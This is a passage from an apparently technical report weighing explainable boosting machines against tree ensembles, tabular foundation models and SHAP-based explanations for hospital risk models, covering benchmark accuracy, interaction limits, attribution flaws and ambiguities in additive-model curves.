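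Five datasets are too few to estimate how much accuracy EBMs give up on average in medicine. But they do show that a hospital can't assume the loss will be negligible just because it was negligible on another medical task.

### When additivity costs most

An EBM with curves and pair maps cannot fully represent an effect that needs three features at once. Suppose two drugs cause harm only when taken together by a patient with kidney disease, and the harm adds $10,000 to the cost of the stay. Each pair map covers two of these factors and averages over patients with and without the third, so it understates the cost for patients with all three.

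The size of the error depends on how common the factors are. If each factor occurs independently in half of all patients, the best possible sum of curves and maps predicts an extra $8,750 for a patient with all three. If each occurs independently in only 10% of patients, it predicts an extra $2,710. But then only one patient in 1,000 has all three, so the error hardly affects the model's average accuracy. An EBM can therefore match an ensemble on a benchmark and still be badly wrong about a rare combination. The ensemble would do better only if its training data included enough patients with that combination.

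The EBM's largest proportional loss on a numerical outcome was on a dataset of noise from airfoils, or wing sections, where its error was 1.94 decibels against 1.45 for LightGBM. Much of that gap probably comes from interactions among three or more features, which the EBM leaves out, because a very different model limited to pairs was about as accurate as the EBM. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) fitted that model to the same data with smooth splines and maps for all ten pairs of the five features, and it explained 92% of the variance. The noise levels have a standard deviation of about 6.9 decibels, so the EBM's error also corresponds to about 92%, and LightGBM's to about 96%.

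Such effects are easier to miss in tables with many features. A table with 46 features has 15,180 groups of three, too many for a program to fit or a person to read. The EBM's largest loss in AUC, 0.038, was on a table with 24 features about whether drivers would accept a coupon. Their answer plausibly depends on the combination of coupon type, time of day and passengers. But a large number of features does not always hurt. On a customer dataset with more than 200 features, the EBM had an AUC of 0.833 and LightGBM 0.829.

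More data should also favour ensembles, because complicated interactions are hard to distinguish from chance in a small sample. TabArena supports this only weakly. Among the ten yes-or-no datasets with fewer than 5,000 rows, the EBM matched or beat LightGBM on four. Among the eight with at least 30,000 rows, it did so on one, but the median gap was nearly the same, at 0.0025 compared with 0.002 for the smaller datasets. The clearest case is a survey of 129,880 airline passengers, where the EBM ranked 1.4% of pairs wrongly and LightGBM 0.5%.

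Noise in the outcome may matter more than the number of rows. Semenova and colleagues argue that simple models do well when outcomes depend heavily on things the data does not record. Consistent with this, the EBM was almost as accurate as LightGBM at predicting insurance expenses and food delivery times, but its error was 25% higher for a physical property of proteins. Wine ratings are an exception, because they depend on the taste of individual judges and yet the EBM's error was 11% higher. If the argument is right, deaths and readmissions are probably good tasks for an EBM in a hospital, and a quantity closely determined by other measurements may not be.

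### Tabular foundation models

Since 2025, tabular foundation models have overtaken tree ensembles in accuracy on many tables. The best-known series, TabPFN, uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, but its developers originally trained it on about 100 million artificial tables instead of text. A hospital gives the network its past patients' rows and outcomes together with a new patient's row, and the network returns a prediction in one pass, without the usual training on the hospital's own patients.

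In June 2026, TabPFN-3 with default settings had the highest rating of any single model on TabArena, 401 points above the EBM and 240 above LightGBM. Newer models have since overtaken it. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark*, which compared 13 models on 19 datasets and was updated in October 2026, rated LimiX-2 at 1,503, TabPFN-3.5 at 1,363 and TabPFN-3 at 961. The two benchmarks use different scales, so their ratings cannot be compared directly.

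The lead in Elo is again a poor guide to the size of the margin. On the diabetes table with 768 people, an earlier version, TabPFNv2, had an AUC of 0.839 after tuning and averaging, and the EBM had 0.840. On a table of Polish company bankruptcies, TabPFNv2 had 0.981 and the EBM had 0.964, a difference that a lender would probably notice.

Foundation models weaken the case for explaining tree ensembles in particular. A hospital that wants the most accurate model available may now have to choose a foundation model. TreeSHAP works only on trees, so the hospital would have to use slower methods that estimate SHAP values by sampling. A hospital that keeps its boosted trees because they are fast to explain is already giving up some accuracy to make its model easier to explain, as it would with an EBM.

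### Attempts to close the gap

Foundation models can also help to build better EBMs. The usual program chooses pairs with FAST, the quick ranking method that can miss real interactions. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*, let TabPFN find the interactions instead. Their method, TabDistill, has four steps:

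1. Fit TabPFN to the data.
2. For each row, hide various combinations of features and record how TabPFN's prediction changes.
3. Find the groups of two or three features whose joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.
4. Count how often each group turns up across the rows, and give the most frequent ones to the EBM as terms.

Jia and colleagues, who include Caruana, tested TabDistill on 79 datasets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten features. They ranked nine ways of choosing one to eight interactions by the accuracy of the resulting EBM. TabDistill ranked better on average than FAST, at 3.5 versus 4.6 for numerical outcomes and 3.1 versus 3.8 for categorical ones. Its choices were also more stable. With 200 samples instead of 500, TabDistill still picked 82% of the same interactions, compared with 55% for FAST.

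TabDistill's advantage shrank as the number of interactions grew. With InterpretML's current defaults, an EBM fits dozens of pairs on a table with ten features, so it would probably include most of the useful ones whichever method ranked them. TabDistill may mainly help by letting an EBM reach a given accuracy with fewer heat maps, which makes the model easier to read. Its three-feature terms could add accuracy that pairs cannot, but a doctor would have to read each one as a stack of heat maps.

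With just four interactions from TabDistill, EBMs had an average rank of 2.3 out of six models on a group of small datasets with numerical outcomes, ahead of XGBoost at 3.3 but behind TabPFN itself at 1.6. This seems to contradict TabArena, where boosted trees usually won on numerical outcomes, but an additive model should do best on small tables with few features. Like Elo, ranks also leave out the size of the difference.

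Another approach is to divide the patients into groups and fit a separate additive model to each, which makes the overall model locally additive. In the example of the two drugs, a model fitted only to patients with kidney disease needs only one map of the two drugs to capture the whole effect. Each patient's prediction is still a sum that a doctor can read. But two groups require twice as many curves and maps, and each model is fitted to fewer patients.

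Dimitriadis and colleagues kept to pairs and changed how the model fits them. Their model, CoGA2M, combines coarse and fine splines for every feature and every pair. They ran it without tuning on the 300 datasets of another benchmark, TALENT, where it came 11th of 29 models on numerical outcomes and 7th of 32 on both yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes with more classes. This is a strong result for an additive model, but including every pair makes the model hard to read, since with 46 features it would have 1,035 maps. They also tried groups of three features in early experiments and saw no significant improvement, so higher-order terms are not a reliable way to gain accuracy.

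### Patients unlike the training data

TabArena tests each model on rows chosen at random from the same table it trained on, but a hospital uses its model on next year's patients, and perhaps on patients at another site. Erickson and colleagues excluded 68 otherwise suitable datasets because a random split would have been wrong for them, for instance because the rows came from different periods. *Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such tasks and tests models on later data, on groups absent from the training data, and on ordinary random splits.

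Additive models may predict more accurately than tree ensembles for some patients unlike any in the training data. Suppose the data includes patients in their eighties and patients with very low sodium, but nobody with both. An additive model can estimate the effect of age from the first group and the effect of sodium from the second, then add the two. This works if the effects are in fact additive. A tree ensemble may never have separated the two effects, and its prediction will depend on which leaves such a patient falls into.

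Dimitriadis and colleagues tested this idea with CoGA2M and LightGBM. They used a search program to find regions inside each dataset that a simpler model could not predict from the remaining data, and held out those regions as the test set. They excluded datasets that were too easy or too hard for both models, which left 22, all with numerical features and outcomes.

Both models were less accurate in the missing regions, but CoGA2M's accuracy fell less than LightGBM's on 18 of the 22 datasets. The measure of accuracy was R², the share of the variance a model explains, which is negative if the model does worse than always guessing the average. On average, LightGBM's R² fell by 0.25 more than CoGA2M's (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49).

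Two datasets, one of them on laptop prices, account for more than 60% of the total difference. Without them the average falls to 0.10, which still favours CoGA2M. A bigger problem for anyone choosing an EBM is that CoGA2M's advantage may come from being smooth rather than from being additive. Its splines can continue a trend across a gap in the data, but an EBM's curves consist of steps, like LightGBM's trees, so EBMs would not share an advantage caused by smoothness. The test also left out changes in the relationship between inputs and outcome, which are common in medicine because hospitals differ in how they treat patients and record data. An additive model has no obvious protection against such changes.

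### When a small difference in AUC changes treatment

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die. Pairing each of them with each survivor gives 90,000 pairs, so a model with an AUC 0.002 higher than another's ranks 180 more pairs correctly. All 180 pairs could involve the same dying patient. Suppose also that the hospital can closely monitor only the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk. If the better model moves one dying patient past 180 survivors, from 250th place to 70th, that patient gets monitoring they would otherwise have missed. If it instead moves each of the 100 dying patients up by about two places, hardly anyone crosses the cut-off and treatment stays almost the same.

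The AUC covers every possible cut-off, but doctors usually act on one. A measure called net benefit compares models at the cut-off that doctors will use:

net benefit = (true alarms / N) − (false alarms / N) × t / (1 − t)

*N* is the number of patients and *t* is the risk at which doctors start treatment. Treating at a risk of 10% implies that finding one patient who needs treatment is worth nine false alarms, because t / (1 − t) is 1/9. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will die. If LightGBM identifies 80 of them and raises 270 false alarms, its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.030, or 0.050. An EBM that identifies 79 with the same number of false alarms has a net benefit of 0.049. The hospital would lose one true alarm per 1,000 patients, which at this cut-off is as bad as nine extra false alarms. Most hospitals could probably accept that in exchange for a model they can check when the alarm leads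 to a cheap precaution such as an extra blood test, but they might not for a decision about intensive care.

Net benefit also depends on calibration, which AUC does not measure. TabArena's ratings for yes-or-no outcomes are based on AUC, so they do not show whether EBMs or boosted trees are better calibrated.

Most hospitals could not reliably detect the typical AUC gap of 0.002 in their own data. Even if two models ranked patients as similarly as in the more favourable pneumonia example (a correlation of 0.95), it would take about 53,000 test patients for that gap to reach two standard errors. On the small diabetes table, each model's AUC varied between test samples with a standard deviation of about 0.024, 12 times the typical gap. A clinic with a few thousand records therefore has little reason to prefer boosted trees on accuracy alone, unless its own comparison shows a much larger difference.

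A hospital that compares the two models should use patients from a later year or another site, and compare individual predictions as well as overall accuracy. If a boosted model and an EBM have almost the same AUC but give a few patients very different risks, those patients may have one of the rare combinations that an EBM cannot represent, or the ensemble may have learned a chance pattern. Doctors can review the patients' records to judge which is more likely, and if the combination does affect risk, the analyst can add it to the EBM as a term.

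## Whether post-hoc explanations describe the ensemble correctly

A hospital that chooses boosted trees over an EBM for their accuracy still has to explain their predictions, usually with SHAP. Critics make three complaints about these explanations: the software calculates the values wrongly, the values measure something other than what the doctor wants to know, and the explanations leave out something important. The first is the least serious for tree ensembles, because TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values exactly.

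### How accurately the software calculates SHAP values

Programs that estimate SHAP values by sampling can make real errors. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compared the SHAP software's rankings of features with rankings by exact Shapley values, using decision trees trained on six tables of yes-or-no features. The two rankings matched completely in only 3.5% of 3,200 cases. This is a strict test, because a tiny error can swap two features with nearly equal values.

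TreeSHAP avoids sampling, but its path-dependent version gives exact values only under its own way of handling unknown features. In the earlier example with two correlated features, it gives 0.45 to the feature that the tree splits on first and 0.15 to the other, while averaging over patients who share the known values gives 0.30 to each. The 0.45 and 0.15 are computed correctly, but a researcher who presents them as averages over similar patients misdescribes them.

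### What one number per feature leaves out

Functional ANOVA is a way of splitting any model into a constant, an effect for each feature alone, an effect for each pair, and so on up to all the features together:

f(x) = μ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + Σ fⱼₖₗ(xⱼ, xₖ, xₗ) + …

The constant is the average prediction. A feature's main effect is the change in the expected prediction when that feature alone becomes known. A pair effect is whatever the two features together add beyond their main effects. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that a Shapley value gives each feature its own main effect plus an equal share of every interaction it joins:

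φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

In the earlier example of two independent features, A and B, the credit of 0.375 mixed a main effect of 0.25 with half of a pair effect of 0.25. From the 0.375 alone, a doctor can't tell whether A matters by itself or only in combination with B.

Effects can also cancel. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to diabetics with high glucose and to non-diabetics with high blood pressure, and 0 to everyone else. (The function is one of Huang and Marques-Silva's, with medical names added.) Each of the three conditions occurs independently in half of the patients, so the average score is 0.5. A diabetic with normal glucose and high blood pressure scores 0:

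| Feature | Main effect | Pair effect with diabetes | Pair effect with glucose | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0 | – | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Normal glucose | −0.25 | −0.25 | – | −0.375 |
| High blood pressure | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.125 |

The model ignores blood pressure in diabetics. An EBM with the right maps would show +0.25 on the blood pressure curve and −0.25 on the map of blood pressure and diabetes, and a reader who added them would see that they cancel. SHAP assigns half of the −0.25 to diabetes, which leaves blood pressure with +0.125.

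### Credit for irrelevant features

Huang and Marques-Silva regard such credit as a basic flaw in SHAP. They call a group of features sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient group that would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed. For the diabetic patient, the only such group consists of diabetes and normal glucose, so blood pressure is irrelevant.

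They checked how often SHAP misleads in this way across all 65,536 yes-or-no functions of four yes-or-no features, with all 16 possible patients for each. An irrelevant feature got more credit than a relevant one for at least one patient in 61.7% of the functions, but in only about 10% of cases when each patient was counted separately. Most of these functions are probably very unlike a clinical model, but the problem also appeared in the trees trained on the six tables, in between 3% and 59% of cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such misrankings can occur with any number of yes-or-no features. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes them to the Shapley formula's use of every possible group of features, including some that should not count.

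Whether the +0.125 is an error depends on the question. SHAP explains the gap between the patient's score and the average score, and learning about the high blood pressure raises the expected score when the diabetes is not yet known. For a doctor who wants to know how much treating the blood pressure would change the prediction, the correct number is zero.

The critics have proposed a correction. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces the expected prediction for each group of known features with 1 if the group guarantees essentially the same prediction, and 0 otherwise. For the diabetic patient, diabetes and glucose each get 0.5, and blood pressure gets zero. In the paper's example, a small tree with two features, ordinary SHAP gives 0 to the feature that decides the prediction and 0.25 to the other, while the corrected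 scores are 1 and 0.

The correction discards information that doctors may want. The new scores are never negative, and they add up to 1 instead of to the gap between the prediction and the average, so they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. They can also be much harder to calculate. A faster variant produced no misrankings on six decision trees where the ordinary software had produced 43. But the critics had already used these trees to show the problem, and Létoffé and colleagues don't guarantee that the variant works for every model.

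### Correlated features

Interventional TreeSHAP can also run the model on unrealistic patients, because it fills in features it treats as unknown with values from background patients. To explain a newborn's risk, for example, it may run the model on a newborn who weighs 80 kg. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) plots such made-up cases for two correlated features, and some lie well outside the training data.

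A small example shows how much these cases can matter. Suppose two blood tests, A and B, are always both high or both low, with half of the patients in each group. A model gives 1 when both are high and 0 when both are low. Let *p* be its score for a patient with only A high, and *q* its score for a patient with only B high, although no such patients exist. For a patient with both high, the interventional credits are:

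- A: 0.25 + (p − q) / 4
- B: 0.25 − (p − q) / 4

The division of credit between A and B depends entirely on predictions for patients who do not exist. If the model uses only A, then *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so A gets 0.5 and B gets nothing. If it uses only B, the credits are reversed, even though the two models make the same prediction for every real patient.

SHAP's original definition, often called conditional or observational, avoids evaluating the model on impossible patients. But as the earlier example of a copied column showed, it can credit a feature that the model never uses. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed this in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* with a linear model of five-year mortality in 25,535 Americans. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional method also credited BMI, which was not in the model but is correlated with features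 that were. The interventional method gave BMI zero credit.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is sometimes grouped with the conditional method, can't make this error. If no tree splits on BMI, a patient's BMI can't affect the path through any tree, so BMI gets zero credit. The method can still shift credit among the features that the trees do use, as the values 0.45 and 0.15 above show.

Chen and colleagues, who include SHAP's developers Lundberg and Lee, reply that neither definition is wrong and that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend the interventional method for explaining a particular model. In a test on loan data, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. The risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. But the model was linear, and in a linear model an interventional SHAP value is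 exactly the change this test measures, so the result was close to guaranteed. The conditional method did better at finding which of 1,000 genes affected a simulated response to a drug, where the aim was to learn about biology rather than the model.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that interventional values can show whether a model depends on BMI or on weight, which helps with debugging. A hospital that wants SHAP to describe its ensemble should therefore use the interventional version, even though part of the description will concern patients the hospital will never see.

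*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same information. Suppose a hospital retrains its model each year, and the model relies more on test A in some years and more on test B in others. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, a stable one has to stay the same, and a complete one has to put one test above the other. Choosing a different definition of importance does not remove this limit, and neither does choosing an EBM, because the result holds for any kind of model. The hospital can, however, give up completeness and report that the two tests are tied.

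### Disagreement between explanation methods

Explanation methods can disagree about the same prediction, which can make it hard for doctors and analysts to check one explanation against another. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction.

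The researchers then measured how much six explanation methods, including LIME and a sampling version of SHAP, disagreed on tabular, text and image data. One of the models was a neural network that predicted a defendant's COMPAS risk category from seven features. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that features one method ranked high tended to be ranked low by the other.

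These figures are weak evidence about TreeSHAP, which the study did not include. Four of the six methods it tested rely on gradients, which are no use for trees because tree predictions change in steps. Disagreement between two methods also doesn't prove that either is wrong. In a linear model, LIME's value for age is roughly the slope, while SHAP's is the slope multiplied by the difference between the patient's age and the average. A patient of exactly average age gets a SHAP value of zero for age however steep the slope is, so the two methods can rank age very differently.

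The way people choose between conflicting explanations is more worrying. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of this kind depends on assumptions, such as what a missing feature means and which patients serve as the comparison, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these assumptions. With a checklist, readers would at least know which question an explanation answers, though not whether it was the right one to ask. Someone who controls a model can also manipulate it so that its explanations look harmless.

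### Whether SHAP values predict the effect of a change

A positive SHAP value for temperature does not imply that a higher temperature would raise the predicted risk, although doctors may read it that way. Suppose two models use only temperature, and both predict a 20% risk at 38.5 °C, rising by 5 percentage points per degree around that value. They differ at other temperatures, and their average predictions are 10% and 30%. For a patient at 38.5 °C, SHAP gives temperature +10 points in the first model and −10 in the second, although a small change in temperature would have the same effect in both.

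Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this observation into a theorem. It covers every method whose credits add up to the gap from the average and which, in an additive model, treats each feature separately. SHAP has both properties. Suppose a user wants to tell from a feature's credit whether raising the feature would raise or lower the prediction. If the model can take many different shapes, no rule for reading the credits can guarantee better results than guessing:

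sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Sensitivity and specificity are the rule's guaranteed success rates on each kind of model, and a coin toss gives a total of 1. The proof keeps the model fixed near the patient and changes it elsewhere to give the credit any desired value.

This is a worst case, and explanations might work better on real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular. They tested whether explanations revealed which direction of change in a feature would raise the prediction, and whether the prediction was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets.

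Neither the theorem nor the experiments strictly cover tree ensembles, because the proof assumes the model can form sloping surfaces and the experiments used only neural networks. But the temperature example works just as well with steps instead of slopes. The misreading also occurs in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' survival.

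A single contribution from an EBM has the same limitation. A value of +0.35 for age 86 doesn't show whether the risk would be higher at 87. To find out, the doctor can look along the age curve and check any maps that include age. With an ensemble, the doctor can run the model again with a different age, a kind of direct test that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. This takes little computation for one feature, but they estimate that reliably checking whether a model responds to any small change in ten features could take about 20,000 runs.

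### Where SHAP and additive models coincide

SHAP leaves out information only about interactions, so its explanation of a model without interactions should be complete. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that for a GAM, interventional SHAP values are exactly the heights of the model's centred curves, even when the features are correlated. They also trained an EBM without pairwise terms on US census data and explained it with sampled SHAP values, which lay almost exactly on the EBM's own curve. SHAP interaction values recover a model with pairwise terms in the same way.

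The scatter of the dots in a SHAP dependence plot gives doctors a rough test of how much the explanation leaves out, because only interactions cause it. If the dots are widely scattered, the plots omit a lot. If they form a thin line for every feature, the ensemble is nearly additive and the plots describe it almost completely. But an EBM could then probably make nearly the same predictions, so the hospital would have little need for the ensemble. This partly supports Rudin's argument that a complete explanation would itself be a usable model.

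Bordt and von Luxburg also extended SHAP to report interactions of any size separately. Including every size gives a full decomposition of the model, but ten features can require 1,023 terms, and large interactions are hard to estimate. In their tests, they could measure a three-feature interaction precisely by sampling, but could only detect a seven-feature one.

Models that relied more on interactions were not always more accurate. On four datasets, a nearest-neighbour model relied heavily on interactions but tended to be less accurate than a GAM. On the more complex datasets, however, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM.

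### Rewriting shallow tree ensembles exactly

Some ensembles need no separate explanation, because a program can rewrite them as additive models. In a tree with at most two levels of splits, each path uses at most two features, so every leaf belongs to either one feature or one pair. The program that Yang, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024) describe in *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* combines all the leaves for each feature into a curve and all the leaves for each pair into a map.

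It then moves anything that a single feature can explain out of the maps and into the curves, a step called purification. Take the tree that gives 1 to patients with both A and B and 0 to everyone else, with each feature present in half of the patients. At first, the whole tree is one map:

| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | 1 | 0 |
| A absent | 0 | 0 |

The rows average 0.5 and 0, so the program subtracts those averages from the map and adds them to A's curve. The columns of the new map average +0.25 and −0.25, which go to B's curve. After centring A's curve, the program has a constant of 0.25, curves that add or subtract 0.25 for each feature, and this map:

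| | B present | B absent |
|---|---|---|
| A present | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| A absent | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The sum still equals the tree's prediction for every patient, so the rewriting is a post-hoc explanation with no error. How much of the prediction is assigned to the curves depends on the patients used for averaging. If A and B each occurred independently in 10% of patients, the same tree would have main effects of only 0.09 each and a pair effect of 0.81 for someone with both.

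A boosted ensemble with two levels of splits has the same form as an EBM, and Yang and colleagues report that it can be more accurate. They suggest that this is because it fits curves and maps together, in whatever order most reduces the error, while an EBM finishes its curves first. Their method works in practice up to three levels. Beyond that, the tables for interactions among four or more features often become too large to process. The number of possible terms also grows quickly. For a table with 46 features it is:

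| Levels of splits | Largest interaction | Possible terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 46 |
| 2 | Two features | 1,081 |
| 3 | Three features | 16,261 |
| 6 | Six features | About 10.9 million |

A real ensemble uses only some of these terms, and Yang and colleagues also delete the least important ones. The readable model is then no longer exactly the one the hospital trained, so someone has to test its accuracy again.

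Whether a model is a glass box or a black box therefore depends on how many features interact at once and how many terms it has, not on whether it is an EBM or a tree ensemble. Hundreds of two-level trees are a glass box once a program has rewritten them as few enough terms for people to read, while an EBM with a thousand maps would be hard for anyone to understand. A hospital can measure how much interactions improve accuracy by training boosted trees with one, two and six levels of splits and comparing them on the same patients. If two levels are as accurate as six, it can use the rewritten two-level model and doesn't need SHAP. If six levels are clearly more accurate, the gain probably comes from combinations of three or more features. SHAP will divide the effects of those combinations among the individual features without showing which ones acted together.

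## Whether an EBM's own graphs can be taken at face value

An EBM needs no separate explanation, because its graphs are the model. If the age curve is at +0.35 for an 86-year-old, the model adds exactly 0.35 to that patient's risk score. But doctors who study the curve usually want to learn about patients, such as how the risk of death changes with age, and the graph is a less reliable guide to that. A model with quite different curves might fit the same data equally well, and a curve can contain patterns caused by the training method or by how doctors treat people.

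### When two features carry the same information

Suppose a table records each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a high fever adds 1 to the risk score. The model can put the whole effect on the Celsius curve or split it evenly between the two curves. It can even put +3 on the Celsius curve and −2 on the Fahrenheit curve, and a doctor who looked only at the Fahrenheit curve would conclude that fever protects patients. All of these versions make the same prediction for every patient, so we can't choose between them by comparing their accuracy.

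This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which functions of other features can reproduce one feature's curve. If some function h₁ of the first feature always equals some function h₂ of the second, then for any number Δ:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) = [f₁(x₁) + Δ·h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − Δ·h₂(x₂)]

Checking the columns for correlation doesn't always reveal the problem. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which one column holds a number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, and another holds the same number without its sign. In a hospital, the first might be how far a patient's sodium is above or below normal, and the second how far it is from normal in either direction. The two columns have a correlation of zero, but a V-shaped curve for the first reproduces the second exactly.

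When columns are identical, cyclic boosting divides the effect almost equally between them, while greedy boosting may give nearly all of it to one. Schulte and Rügamer (2025), in *Additive Model Boosting*, studied related procedures, mostly with straight lines and splines instead of trees. They proved that when boosting updates all the terms at once and the features are redundant, it converges to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Splitting an effect of 1 equally between two columns gives 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, while assigning it all to one gives 1. The equal split comes from the training method, so it is not evidence that both columns matter.

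If two columns are similar but not identical, the data can separate them, but training may stop too soon. For example, two laboratory results on the same scale might have a correlation of 0.9, with only the first affecting the outcome, at a true slope of 1. A program that updates both slopes in each round, with a learning rate of 0.04, reaches slopes of about 0.58 and 0.40 after 50 rounds. Together these already explain 97% of the effect's variance, but the second slope takes about 575 rounds to fall below 0.05. With noisy outcomes, predictions for the held-back patients may stop improving long before then. Schulte and Rügamer also found that boosting converges more slowly when features are more strongly correlated.

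In the hospital readmission model of Caruana and colleagues, for example, the four largest contributions to a real patient's score came from the number of inpatient stays ever (+0.31), in the last 12 months (+0.30), in the last six months (+0.28) and in the last three months (+0.21). A stay in the last three months is included in all four counts. The total of +1.11 is therefore much more trustworthy than how it is split among them, and a doctor shouldn't conclude that old stays matter more than recent ones.

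### Penalising overlapping curves

Siems and colleagues tried to make the division less arbitrary by adding a penalty to the training error:

error + λ × average |correlation between fᵢ(xᵢ) and fⱼ(xⱼ)|

The average covers all pairs of features. When two columns are identical, the penalty pushes the model to use only one of them, and in 40 runs from different random starts, the choice was random. When the columns had a correlation of 0.9 and only the first affected the outcome, the model used the first more often.

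On a dataset of California house prices, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other out without the penalty, but were nearly flat with it. The penalty reduced the average correlation between curves from about 0.2 to 0.05, but increased the prediction error by about 10%. It also requires a model that can be trained by gradient descent, such as an additive model built from neural networks, so a hospital can't simply add it to an EBM.

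Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out that choosing one of two identical columns is just as arbitrary as splitting the effect between them. Choosing one makes the graphs look tidier, but a doctor who sees a flat curve for the other column may wrongly dismiss that column. Even uncorrelated curves can depend on each other non-linearly, which makes their separate contributions hard to interpret.

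Zhang and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an outcome depended directly on features 1, 5 and 6, while feature 3 carried much of the same information as feature 5. A model using those three features had an error of 0.528. Replacing feature 5 with feature 3 raised the error to only 0.539, an increase about as large as the variation between runs. They recommend giving experts several models from the Rashomon set, the group of models with nearly the best accuracy, instead of only the most accurate one. If the sodium curve rises in all of them, a doctor has better reason to believe the rise than if it appears in only one.

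### Similar accuracy, different stories

Different training methods can also produce different curves from the same data. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained nine kinds of GAM, all without pair maps, on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. Four of the best, including the EBM, had average AUCs between 0.864 and 0.866.

On the COMPAS data about repeat offending, a spline GAM showed a strong effect of race, while an EBM trained greedily showed almost none. The spline GAM also showed risk rising steeply with length of stay in jail, while a third GAM showed no effect. Someone checking the data for racial bias could have reached opposite conclusions depending on which model they used.

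Race had a modest effect, and other features could substitute for it, so the greedy EBM rarely selected it. The standard EBM of the time cycled through all the features and showed a larger effect of race. Current EBMs rely mostly on greedy steps, so a flat curve in one of them is probably weaker evidence of no effect than a flat curve in the cyclic EBMs that Chang and colleagues tested.

They also tested how well each method recovered known curves, using real features and simulated outcomes. They scored each method from 0 (furthest from the true curves) to 100 (closest), took its worst score across several kinds of true curve, and averaged those worst scores over six datasets. The EBM scored 38, splines 35 and the greedy EBM 23, but XGBoost restricted to single splits scored 52.

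One of these simulations casts doubt on a finding from the real data. In intensive care records, the EBM's curve for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues thought doctors probably treat patients more aggressively above these round numbers, which lowers the patients' risk. But when they replaced the real deaths with outcomes simulated from a smooth curve, the EBM's curve still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. The dips may reflect real treatment thresholds, but the curve alone is weak evidence for them.

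The explanation for another sudden drop in risk in the same records has much better support, because there is a record of how missing values were filled in. The drop occurs at 332 on a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. This was the average value, and someone had entered it for every patient without a measurement. These patients were usually healthier, which explains the low risk. The EBM captured the drop, while the spline model smoothed it over and distorted the curve on both sides.

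### Moving effects between curves and maps

Pair maps add another ambiguity, because a model can move part of an effect from a map to a curve without changing any prediction. Suppose the score is 1 for patients who have both conditions A and B, and 0 for everyone else. Two versions of the model are:

| | Curve for A, if present | Curve for B, if present | Map of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 if both are present |
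| Version 2 | +1 | +1 | −1 if either or both are present |

Both versions give a score of 1 to a patient with both conditions and 0 to everyone else. But a reader of version 1 would conclude that each condition is harmless alone and dangerous in combination, while a reader of version 2 would conclude that each is dangerous and their interaction is protective.

*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) resolves this with purification, which also helps turn shallow tree ensembles into readable curves and maps. Purification moves the average of each row and column of a map into the curves. If the features are correlated, adjusting the columns can disturb the rows, so the process repeats until every average is zero. The paper proves that it converges quickly. After purification, both versions above are the same model.

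Because the averages depend on the patients, a purified curve can even change direction between two groups of patients while the model and its prediction for any given patient stay the same. Suppose taking a drug adds 1 to the score of patients with kidney disease and subtracts 1 from the score of patients without it, and doctors prescribe the drug equally often to both kinds of patient. In a clinic where 80% of patients have kidney disease, the purified curve shows the drug raising the score by 0.6, but on a ward where only 20% have it, the curve shows the drug lowering the score by 0.6.

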